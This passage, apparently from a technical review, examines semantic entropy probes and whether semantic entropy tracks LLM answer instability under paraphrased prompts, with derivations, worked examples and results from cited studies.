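| Average token log-probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |

Sampled semantic entropy beat the probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes only barely. The probe did fairly well on BioASQ but poorly on MedicalQA, a set of hard medical questions, where it did slightly worse than average token log-probability. For Ministral on MedicalQA, sampled semantic entropy scored 0.772 and the probe only 0.539, so the probe lost most of the useful signal there. Each test set had about 150 questions, so single results are imprecise. Phillips and colleagues always trained and tested on the same dataset, so their results don't test the claim that semantic entropy probes transfer better.

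Other work supports the basic finding less directly. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that hidden states form distinct groups according to how probable the model's intended meaning is. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses the probes to detect errors in systems that answer from retrieved documents, and cites a precision loss of about 10% compared with sampled semantic entropy.

Li and colleagues also benchmark semantic entropy probes, and the results vary by model. On question answering, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.63 for sampled semantic entropy, but both scored 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is surprisingly large for a probe meant to approximate semantic entropy. SAPLMA, an accuracy probe in the same benchmark, also scored 0.81 for that model.

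### How independent is a probe?

Behavioural tests and semantic entropy computed from sampled text both depend on the model's outputs. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, a consistency test finds no variation and semantic entropy is zero. The two results agree because both reflect the same behaviour, so the second adds little to the first. Semantic entropy computed this way is best regarded as another behavioural measure, even when it uses token probabilities.

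Activations can provide more independent evidence. The network computes its outputs from them, and different activations can lead to the same output, so they may contain information that the text doesn't. When Phillips and colleagues tested Qwen3 on TriviaQA, many questions had a semantic entropy of zero, including some that the model answered wrongly. The accuracy probe gave these questions a wide range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong answers.

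The objection is that a semantic entropy probe learns to ignore this difference. Its training data gives consistent wrong answers the same "low" label as consistent right ones, so a perfect probe would reproduce semantic entropy, including its blind spots. The probe can also inherit clustering errors. If the entailment test wrongly splits long answers, the probe may learn to flag questions that invite long answers. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, the accuracy probe beat the semantic entropy probe in 9 of the 12 combinations, as expected if the training target limits the semantic entropy probe. But accuracy probes need graded answers, and Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that they transfer less well to new kinds of question.

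The choice of layer also affects how independent a probe's evidence is. The network turns the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt directly into probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the answer is a single word, that token almost determines its meaning, so a probe on the last layer may add little to the token probabilities. A probe on an earlier layer is more likely to provide separate evidence.

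Deeper access to a model also does not guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.661 for black-box methods, 0.665 for gray-box methods and 0.659 for white-box methods. Scores differed far more among individual white-box methods, with one at 0.75 and another at 0.57.

Phillips and colleagues combined the accuracy probe with sampled semantic entropy on TriviaQA, which directly tests whether the probe improves detection. AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910 for Qwen3 and from 0.752 to 0.785 for Gemma 3, but fell from 0.884 to 0.863 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.823 to 0.796 for Ministral. They did not combine sampled semantic entropy with the semantic entropy probe, so how much that probe adds to the measure it approximates is still unknown.

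## What is instability under prompt variation, and how is it related to semantic entropy in theory?

A model is unstable under prompt variation if its answer changes when someone rewords the question without changing what it asks. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to one fixed wording. The two are separate parts of a model's total uncertainty about a question, and either can be large while the other is close to zero. There are still reasons to expect them to rise together, mainly that when a model is almost undecided between two answers, a slight change in wording can be enough to switch its answer.

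### How behavioural tests measure instability

A typical test rewrites a question in several ways, collects one answer to each version and scores how well the answers agree. Testers usually choose greedy decoding, which removes random sampling, so any change in the answer comes from the wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, put about 53,000 multiple-choice questions to 34 models in six wordings each. On average, the models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

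The size of the problem depends on how a test scores agreement. Suppose a model answers ten paraphrases of the question about Australia's capital with Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The simplest score is the share of variants that give the most common answer, which Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, call paraphrase consistency, or PC@k:

$$PC@k = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

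Here $k$ is the number of variants and $n_a$ is the number that give answer $a$. In the example, PC@10 is 0.7, and its lowest possible value is 0.1.

Flouro and Chadwick report an average of only 23.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 55.9% after they removed about a third of its parameters. I wouldn't put much weight on the improvement, because the work comes from a company with a patent pending on its research, and answers in different formats seem to have counted as different answers. In a second test with 50 prompts of each kind, the same pruning raised PC@10 only from 0.296 to 0.316 on school mathematics and lowered it from 0.440 to 0.232 on factual questions. One of their examples usefully shows that a model can become more consistent and still be wrong. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave several answers, including Jupiter, and had a PC@k of 0.2. The pruned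 model answered "the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases and scored 0.6.

The flip rate compares each variant with the original question:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j \neq a_0]$$

where $a_0$ is the answer to the original wording and $a_j$ the answer to variant $j$. If the original wording gives Canberra in the example, the flip rate is 0.3. If it gives Sydney, the flip rate is 0.8, although the answers to the ten paraphrases are the same.

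*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) reports average flip rates of about 0.07 to 0.17 on medical multiple-choice questions for 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 12% of the variants, but for 26% of the questions it was right on some wordings and wrong on others. The models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which sometimes contributed to the instability. On the easier of the two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 0.07 in compressed form and 0.03 at full precision, though for most models the two rates differed less.

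A related score compares the original answer with the majority over all the wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to show how overall accuracy can hide changes on individual questions. The study tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly as originally worded and 38.4% by majority vote. But the original wording and the majority received different labels (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 13.9% of the questions, because gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others in the accuracy figure. Of the questions GPT-4.1 got right in their original wording, 11.3% were no longer right by majority. For GPT-4o the figure was 31.9%, partly because it declined to answer more often when the question was reworded.

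The entropy of the answers to the paraphrases depends on the whole distribution. In the example it is 0.80 nats. If three paraphrases had each led to a different wrong answer, PC@10 would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94. Faghih and colleagues divide the entropy by log $k$, which puts it between 0 and 1. On SimpleQA they report an average of 0.12 for GPT-4.1 and 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the smaller model looks more stable.

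However, these values are entropies over labels, not over the answers. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on about 80% of the questions, and a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves the label "incorrect" unchanged. Qwen 2.5 7B scored just 0.02 because it declined to answer 97% of the time. For mathematics, the researchers also treated each wrong number as a separate answer and found variation that right-or-wrong labels had missed. A comparison of such scores with semantic entropy should therefore cluster the answers by meaning in both cases.

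Questions of opinion or morality have no answer key, so consistency is often the main thing a tester can measure. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, proposed semantic graph entropy for moral questions. They had a language model paraphrase each question five times and collected the answers. A model then summarised each answer as a "rule of thumb", a short statement of the principle behind it. They represent each rule by its embedding and give it a weight proportional to its total similarity to the others. The score combines the entropy of these weights with the average similarity, and higher values mean more consistency. (The printed formula would normally give values above 1, whereas all the reported scores are below 1, so it probably contains an error.)

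Despite its name, this measure is not an entropy over meanings. It mostly reflects the average similarity, because the weights are equal both when all the rules agree and when they all differ to the same degree. When Bonagiri and colleagues applied the measure directly to the answers of 11 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681. They conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. The score alone doesn't show this, because two answers that express the same view in different words can also have a similarity below 1. Better support comes from human judgements of whether pairs of answers meant the same, which correlated with the score at 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules of thumb.

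### Checking that paraphrases mean the same thing

A rewording that changes a question's meaning can also change the right answer. Alkaeed and colleagues give the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", whose embeddings may be very similar. A model should respond differently to these prompts, but a test that treated them as paraphrases would count the difference as instability.

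Even a small share of paraphrases that change the right answer can distort the results. If 5% of the paraphrases in a test do this, a model that always answers correctly has a flip rate of 5%. With ten paraphrases per question, about 40% of the questions (1 − 0.95^10) include at least one such paraphrase. If any disagreement counts as instability, the model would be rated unstable on all of those questions, although a majority vote would hardly change.

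The clinical study shows how much work proper checking takes:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten variants of each of 200 questions. Each variant made a different kind of change, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or turning active sentences into passive ones. The answer options stayed the same.
2. Three entailment classifiers compared each variant with the original in both directions. A variant passed if at least two classifiers gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more both ways, with a low probability of contradiction. Of the 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed.
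3. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, judged whether the clinical meaning was exactly the same and rejected 23 variants. A clinician reviewed the same 1,776 variants without seeing their decisions.
4. The clinician took a second look at the 23 rejected variants and reinstated eight, which left 1,761.

The second step checks questions with the same bidirectional entailment test that semantic entropy uses to group answers, so a variant that drops a detail such as the patient's age fails.

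The variants in the final set probably preserve the original meaning, since the clinician rejected fewer than 1% of those that had passed the entailment test. But only one clinician reviewed them, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. Nobody reviewed the 224 variants that failed the entailment test. Some of these may have preserved the meaning while changing the wording more than the variants that passed, and leaving them out would make the models look more stable than they are.

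Faghih and colleagues also combined a language-model judge with an entailment classifier to filter paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs of questions, with the lowest agreement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each GSM8K paraphrase too, the share of problems on which the original answer differed from the majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. They take this as confirmation that their conclusions don't depend on the filter. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones, a third to a half of the measured instability on this dataset disappeared with better checking.

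Lunardi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence that their paraphrases were good, namely that the number of different answers to a question grew as they added wordings. But this number can never fall when answers are added, and a paraphrase that changed the question would also make it grow. They acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks, so some of their 15% to 30% may be false instability. Smaller tests can be checked entirely by hand. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) used 200 opinion questions with five human-validated paraphrases each, and still found clear differences between models. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable of the five models.

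### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Assume now that the paraphrases are sound, and that a tester has $m$ wordings of one question. Let $p_w(c)$ be the probability that the model's answer to wording $w$ has meaning $c$. If the tester picks a wording at random and samples one answer, the probability of each meaning is the average over the wordings:

$$\bar{p}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{w=1}^{m} p_w(c)$$

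The entropy of this pooled distribution is the total uncertainty about the answer when the wording is unknown. Substituting the average for the first $\bar{p}(c)$ in the entropy formula gives

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}(c)\log \bar{p}(c) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_w \sum_c p_w(c)\log \bar{p}(c)$$

The remaining logarithm can be written as $\log \bar{p}(c) = \log p_w(c) - \log \frac{p_w(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}$, which splits the sum in two:

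$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_w SE(w)}_{\text{within-prompt uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_w \sum_c p_w(c)\log\frac{p_w(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}}_{\text{between-prompt disagreement}}$$

The first term is the average semantic entropy of the individual wordings. The second is the mutual information between wording and answer. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, a 2022 paper on choosing prompts, describes mutual information as the reduction in one variable's entropy when the other is known, so here it is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The paper looks for prompts with high mutual information between the model's input and its response, since different inputs should usually get different responses, but the ideal value is zero when the inputs are wordings of the same question.

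*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same decomposition to a model's next-token predictions in different passages. It notes that the second term can't be negative, because the entropy of an average distribution is never lower than the average of the entropies. With paraphrases, the term is zero only when every wording gives the same distribution of answers. Its maximum is log $m$, reached when each wording always produces one answer that no other wording produces.

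The two terms add up to the total only if the same set of meanings applies to every wording. A tester therefore has to cluster the answers to all the wordings together, using one version of the question as context for the entailment test. Clustering each wording's answers separately would give a semantic entropy for each wording, but the tester couldn't tell which clusters share a meaning across wordings.

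The decoding method affects how a test's results relate to the formula. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so the entropy over the answers to the paraphrases comes entirely from disagreement between prompts. But this disagreement can differ from that between the model's underlying answer distributions, because greedy decoding turns a probability of 55% into a certainty. If a tester instead samples one answer per wording at a temperature of 1, the answers reflect both terms of the formula, within-prompt entropy and between-prompt disagreement, and the tester cannot separate them.

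Bonagiri and colleagues put 500 moral questions to a model at different temperatures, either repeating the same question five times or using five paraphrases. Higher temperatures made answers to the repeated question less consistent but hardly changed consistency across paraphrases. They infer that consistency across paraphrases is an intrinsic property of a model. The decomposition suggests a different reading, in which within-prompt uncertainty grows with temperature, so between-prompt disagreement must shrink if the total stays the same. A flat total therefore doesn't show that both parts are constant, though this is only an analogy because the experiment measured similarity, not entropy over meanings.

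Separating the terms requires several samples for each wording. Small samples exaggerate the between-prompt term because they usually make entropy estimates too low, and this error tends to be larger for the individual wordings than for the pool, which has more samples. For example, if five wordings all produce the same five meanings with equal probability, the true between-prompt term is zero, but with ten samples per wording the average estimate is about 0.19 nats.

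### Two wordings and two possible answers

Suppose a question has two wordings, and the model answers each with a single token, A or B. In the first case, the model answers A with 55% probability and B with 45% under both wordings. In the second, it answers A with 98% probability under one wording and B with 98% probability under the other.

| | Both wordings favour A slightly | Each wording strongly favours a different answer |
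|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, by wording | 55% and 55% | 98% and 2% |
| Average semantic entropy (nats) | 0.688 | 0.098 |
| Between-prompt disagreement (nats) | 0 | 0.595 |
| Entropy of the pooled answers (nats) | 0.688 | 0.693 |
| Greedy answers | A and A | A and B |
| Share giving the most common greedy answer | 1 | 0.5 |

The pooled entropy is almost the same in both cases, but it comes mostly from variation within each wording in the first case and from differences between wordings in the second. In the first case, semantic entropy is near its maximum for two answers, and a consistency test with greedy decoding detects no inconsistency. In the second case, semantic entropy is low for each wording, and the consistency test shows that the answer depends entirely on the wording.

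So neither quantity determines the other. Semantic entropy is calculated from the answers to one wording, which give no direct information about the answers to another. A model that gives A with 98% probability for every wording has the same semantic entropy, 0.098 nats, as the model in the second case. You couldn't distinguish the two models by drawing more samples from the same prompt, or even by knowing the exact token probabilities for that prompt.

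Although neither determines the other, one does limit the other when the number of possible answers is small. With $K$ possible meanings the pooled entropy can't exceed log $K$, so

$$\text{between-prompt disagreement} \leq \log K - \text{average semantic entropy}$$

If a question has two possible answers and the average semantic entropy is 0.688 nats, between-prompt disagreement can be at most 0.005 nats. So when semantic entropy is very high on yes-or-no questions, the answer distributions can't differ much between prompts. Open-ended questions allow more disagreement because $K$, the number of possible answers, is larger.

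### Why the two may still rise together

Flip rates can be high even when between-prompt disagreement is low, because greedy decoding selects the most probable answer however small its lead. If A has a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under the other, with B as the only alternative, the greedy answer changes from A to B. The between-prompt disagreement is only 0.005 nats, because the two distributions are nearly identical.

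This gives a reason to expect semantic entropy to predict greedy flips. For one-token answers, the gap between the two candidates is

$$g = \log P(A) - \log P(B)$$

which equals the difference between the scores that the network computes before softmax. A rewording moves the gap up or down, and the greedy answer flips if the gap changes sign. At 55% against 45% the gap is 0.20, and at 98% against 2% it is 3.89, so the second model needs a push about 19 times as large. If the shifts caused by rewording follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a flip is 42% for the first model and about 1 in 20,000 for the second.

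The prediction depends on the size of the shifts. With a standard deviation of 3, the chances become 47% and 10%, so low semantic entropy is much less reassuring. The prediction also assumes that confident answers are no easier to move than uncertain ones. For each wording to strongly favour a different answer, the shift would have to be 7.8, which is practically impossible with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers often find such switches, the simple model is wrong.

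In free text, a model may be nearly tied between two wordings of the same answer, and a flip between them is harmless. If the clustering is correct, semantic entropy does not count such ties as uncertainty, which is an advantage over token-level measures.

Weak knowledge could also raise both semantic entropy and instability under prompt variation. If a model has learned little about a question, several answers may have similar probabilities, so changing the random seed or small details of the wording can change which one it gives. If it has seen one answer many times in training, it should give that answer under most seeds and wordings, whether or not the answer is correct.

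Faghih and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though they didn't measure semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's answers received more than one label across the wordings for 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 54% of the others. On GSM8K, the figures were 26% and 36%. GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern on SimpleQA, with 44% and 23%, but the labels there don't record a change from one wrong answer to another. In the clinical study, most models had higher flip rates on MedQA than on DiagnosisQA, where their accuracy was higher.

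If difficulty raises both semantic entropy and instability, however, their correlation may be of little use for predicting whether the answer to an individual question is stable. The two would rise together in a test that mixes easy and hard questions, because both are higher on the hard ones. Among questions of similar difficulty, where a tester would most need to tell stable answers from unstable ones, the relationship could be much weaker.

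A confident answer can also depend on wording. Faghih and colleagues suggest two likely mechanisms but did not test them. Paraphrases may activate different routes to what a model has learned, and models may rely on surface patterns from their training data. If one phrase is strongly associated with A and its synonym with B, the model answers A to one prompt and B to the other, each with near certainty, so semantic entropy is low for both.

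The kind of rewording also matters. Alkaeed and colleagues found that reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, and that replacing clinical terms with everyday language caused many flips too. Expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive sentences generally caused fewer. The semantic entropy of the original prompt doesn't depend on how the prompt is then reworded, so it can at best indicate how easily an answer might change, not which rewording will change it.

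## Does semantic entropy track instability under prompt variation in practice?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would estimate semantic entropy from repeated answers to one wording of each question, measure how often the answer changes when the question is reworded, and report the correlation. The closest studies each cover part of that comparison. Their results are compatible with a positive relationship, but none shows that a question's semantic entropy predicts whether rewording will change the answer.

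### What a direct test would have to control

Sampling alone could produce a correlation between semantic entropy and instability. Suppose a model answers Canberra with 60% probability, Sydney with 30% and Melbourne with 10%, however the question is worded. Two sampled answers then agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), whether they come from the same wording or different ones. If a tester samples one answer per wording, questions with high semantic entropy will look unstable under rewording even if the wording has no effect.

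Flouro and Chadwick call greedy decoding essential because it avoids this problem. An earlier paper, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), samples the model's answers both to several paraphrases and to one fixed prompt at a range of temperatures. Sampling noise affects both sets of scores, so a correlation between them would partly reflect that noise.

It also matters whether the correlation is across questions or across models. Suppose model A has a semantic entropy of 0.2 nats on every question and changes its answer to 5% of them when they are reworded, while model B has a semantic entropy of 1.0 nats on every question and changes 25%. The model with higher entropy is less stable, but within each model entropy is the same for every question, so it can't identify the unstable ones. Pooling the questions from both models would give a positive correlation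 that comes entirely from the difference between the models.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the measured correlation. If semantic entropy estimates from two separate sets of ten samples correlate at 0.8, and flip rates from two separate sets of paraphrases correlate at 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.45 (0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.7)). A modest correlation in a future study could therefore reflect a fairly strong true relationship.

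### POSIX and the entropy of replies across wordings

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced an index of prompt sensitivity and plotted it against an entropy, which makes their work easy to mistake for the missing test. The index starts with $N$ wordings of one prompt, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and the model's reply to each, $y_1$ to $y_N$. It measures how much the probability of a reply changes when a different wording replaces the one that produced it:

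$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}, \qquad \psi = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in reply $y_j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the change per token when wording $x_i$ replaces $x_j$. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the prompts in a dataset.

For example, a model might give one-token replies to two wordings of a question. Its reply to the first is "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.8 under that wording and 0.4 under the second. Its reply to the second is "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.5 under that wording and 0.1 under the first. The two values of $d$ are 0.69 and 1.61, so $\psi$ is their mean, 1.15, which can be calculated without an answer key. $\psi$ would be zero if each reply had the same probability under both wordings.

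Chatterjee and colleagues used prompts from MMLU and from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. For each prompt they made 20 variants with spelling errors, 20 with a different template and 20 paraphrases. They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the index rose with the number of different replies to the variants and with the entropy of the reply frequencies, and it fell as the replies became more similar.

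But this is not semantic entropy, because it counts how often each string appears across the different wordings. It therefore mainly measures disagreement between prompts, as the index does. The plot shows that two measures of prompt sensitivity agree, which could be true even if neither were related to within-prompt uncertainty.

The strength of the agreement is also unknown, because Chatterjee and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. They divided the entropy values into bins and plotted the average index in each bin, which removes the scatter between individual prompts and can make a weak trend look strong. They also pooled all eight models and all three types of variation. Template changes gave an index above 0.8 for every model on MMLU, while paraphrases gave an index below 0.2 for seven of the eight. If template changes also produced more varied replies, the pooled plot would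 slope upwards even if entropy and the index were unrelated among the paraphrases.

### How much variation rewording adds

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the variation within one prompt with the variation across wordings for 42 models and 30 queries, using five versions of each query and 20 responses per version. The average similarity between two responses was 0.821 when they came from the same prompt and 0.781 when one came from the original prompt and the other from a paraphrase.

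Rewording therefore lowered the average similarity by only 0.04. Average dissimilarity was 0.179 between responses to the same prompt and 0.219 between responses to different wordings, so about four fifths of the dissimilarity across wordings occurs even when the wording stays the same. On these queries, a tester who sampled one prompt repeatedly would see most of the variation found by using several wordings.

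These averages don't show whether the queries with the most varied responses were also the ones that rewording affected most. If rewording shifted every query's responses by the same small amount, the averages would be the same and the correlation across queries would be zero.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They collected 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions and asked each model every question 30 times at a temperature of 1. They measured repeatability as the average similarity between those 30 answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then rewrote each question with five instructions on how to reason, such as "think step by step" or starting from a prior belief and updating it, and collected 30 answers to each version.

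They call agreement across the five versions reproducibility. To measure it, they averaged the embeddings of the 30 answers to each version into a single point, or centroid, and then calculated the average similarity between the five centroids. GPT-5 scored 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962 for reproducibility, and its reproducibility was higher on 13 of the 15 questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968 and 0.966, a difference that was not statistically significant.

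Taken at face value, GPT-5's answers varied more when the question stayed the same than when it changed. That is almost certainly an effect of the averaging, which removes most of the variation between individual answers before the comparison. Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that centroids may produce higher scores for this reason. A short calculation gives an idea of how much higher. Let $s$ be the average cosine similarity between two answers to the same version, and $c$ the average similarity between answers to two different versions. If the embeddings all have length 1, the similarity of two centroids of 30 answers is approximately

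$$\cos(\bar{e}_v, \bar{e}_{v'}) \approx \frac{c}{s + (1-s)/30}$$

The denominator is the squared length of a centroid, which is less than 1 because the answers point in slightly different directions. If the version of the question made no difference, $c$ would equal $s$. For GPT-5, a rescaled repeatability of 0.932 corresponds to $s = 0.864$. With $c = s$, the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling. The table compares this baseline with the reported scores and gives estimates, from the same formula, of the similarity between single answers to different versions.

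| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers, same question (reported) | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Centroids, different versions (reported) | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Centroids, if the version had no effect | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Single answers, different versions (estimated) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The estimates in the last row assume that the answers to each version are as similar to one another as the answers to the original question are. If they are more similar, the true values are higher. The baseline of 0.997 hardly depends on this assumption, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the reasoning instructions changed the answers somewhat.

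The instructions ask for a different kind of response, so they are not pure paraphrases. GPT-5's answers averaged 1,586 tokens for the original questions and 2,580 for the rewritten ones, and some of the measured difference may come from the extra material.

Dalla Pria and colleagues don't report how repeatability and reproducibility correlate across the 15 questions. GPT-5's answers were least repeatable when it was asked whether reduced testing could explain the apparent decline in cases, and Gemini's were least repeatable when it was asked why reported human cases had declined. Both models' answers were least reproducible on a different question, whether H5N1 can pass from one person to another. This is weak evidence against a close relationship, because the scores lie close together and the centroid method distorts one of them. The paper's supplement gives the scores for each question,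 so anyone could calculate the correlation, though with 15 questions it would be very imprecise.

### Errors that a different wording corrects

If semantic entropy tracks instability, it should be higher for wrong answers that a change of wording can correct than for those that stay wrong under every wording. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors in roughly this way and compared how existing detection methods score them. They didn't test semantic entropy, but seven of the methods they compared use some other estimate of uncertainty.

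They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer them without reference material, and varied three things:

- the wording, with 30 paraphrases of each question
- the instruction, with three ways of asking for a short answer and a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain
- the decoding, with greedy decoding and four combinations of temperature (0.2 or 0.7) and nucleus cut-off (0.80 or 0.95)

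A question the model first got wrong counts as a correctable error if any of these conditions produced the right answer. If none did, it counts as expressed uncertainty if the model said at least once that it didn't know, and as a persistent error otherwise. Kim and colleagues call correctable errors "semantic illusions" and persistent ones "confabulations". The second term is confusing because in the *Nature* paper a confabulation is an error that changes from one sample to the next.

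The table gives results with and without the fourth instruction. The score is each method's estimate, from 0 to 1, that an answer is a hallucination, averaged over the seven uncertainty-based methods.

| | Persistent errors | Correctable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without "I don't know" instruction** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
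| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **With "I don't know" instruction** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Without the extra instruction, the seven methods gave correctable errors an uncertainty score 0.11 lower than persistent ones. If the scores tracked sensitivity to wording, correctable errors should have scored higher. The gap may not be meaningful, though, because the methods differ a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With the instruction, the two scores were the same. These results give no sign that uncertainty scores single out the errors that rewording can correct.

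These results are still weaker evidence against semantic entropy than they look, because a persistent error is not necessarily a stable answer. Kim and colleagues classify errors by whether the right answer ever appears, so a model that gives a different wrong answer to every paraphrase counts as persistently wrong. They acknowledge that persistent errors may vary across wordings. Semantic entropy would probably be high in such cases, which would raise the average score for persistent errors.

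The other category, correctable errors, may include questions that the model got right only by lucky guesses. A model that finds the right answer on 5% of independent attempts will find it at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. For the median question in this category, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. An error also counts as correctable if a change of decoding setting fixes it, so some of these errors may depend on sampling more than on wording.

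The same 17% could come from two different models. One answers every wording correctly with a probability of 0.17 and gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.83, so each wording has a semantic entropy of 0.46 nats. The other always answers five wordings correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the other 25, so every wording has a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy would flag the question only in the first case. Kim and colleagues ran each paraphrase with several decoding settings, so their data could help distinguish the two, but they report only how well the labels agree. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's responses had the same text only 34% of the time, while the labels agreed 85% of the time.

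Kim and colleagues also grouped the uncertainty-based methods by the signal they use. Methods based on consistency between answers were the best of these at correcting the correctable errors, which fits the idea that such errors involve competing answers. Methods that use a model's internal states were the best at detecting persistent errors. Each group contains only a few methods, and the methods also differ in ways other than their signal.

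### Whether uncertainty scores survive rewording

A tester who computes semantic entropy for one wording of a question usually wants to learn about the question itself. That works only if other wordings would give similar values, or at least rank the questions in a similar order. Nobody seems to have measured this for semantic entropy either, but related scores change with wording.

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, had seven models classify sentences from biomedical abstracts as stating a direct causal link, a conditional one, a correlation or no relationship. GPT-4o-mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, bringing the total to 18,366 sentences. The researchers computed the entropy of each model's probabilities for the four options. Since each option is a separate meaning, this is a close equivalent of semantic entropy that needs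 no sampling or clustering.

Accuracy was practically the same for the original sentences and the paraphrases, but entropy differed significantly (p < 0.001) for the Pythia and Dolly models. The Pythia models were more uncertain about the paraphrases. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss these differences.

The change was probably small, though. With this many sentences, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The Pythia models' average entropy was 1.32 to 1.34 nats, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07, and the maximum for four options is 1.39, so there was little room for a large increase. These models were essentially guessing, with an accuracy of 23% to 25%, so their results are a poor guide to how wording affects the uncertainty of a model that can do the task.

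Chatterjee and colleagues found that even when a model gave exactly the same reply to every variant of a prompt, the probability of that reply differed between variants, and POSIX rose with the size of these differences. A model's confidence can thus depend on the wording even when its answer doesn't, which could also affect semantic entropy. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and a single alternative with a different meaning has the remaining probability, semantic entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.50 nats, while the greedy answer stays the same.

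Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested the effect of prompt changes on five confidence scores. They used nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. For scores that depend on the answer, they kept the question fixed and varied the instruction in ten ways, all of which asked for a brief answer. For stated confidence, they varied the request for a rating in seven ways. They defined robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of the score across prompts:

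$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{Std}_j\!\left(f_{ij}\right)$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the confidence for question $i$ with prompt $j$.

P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, had the highest average AUROC of the five scores but was among the less robust. The table shows how far each score moved on one question put to GPT-4o.

| Score | Lowest | Highest | Robustness |
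|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Answer probability | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answer probability with Platt scaling | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

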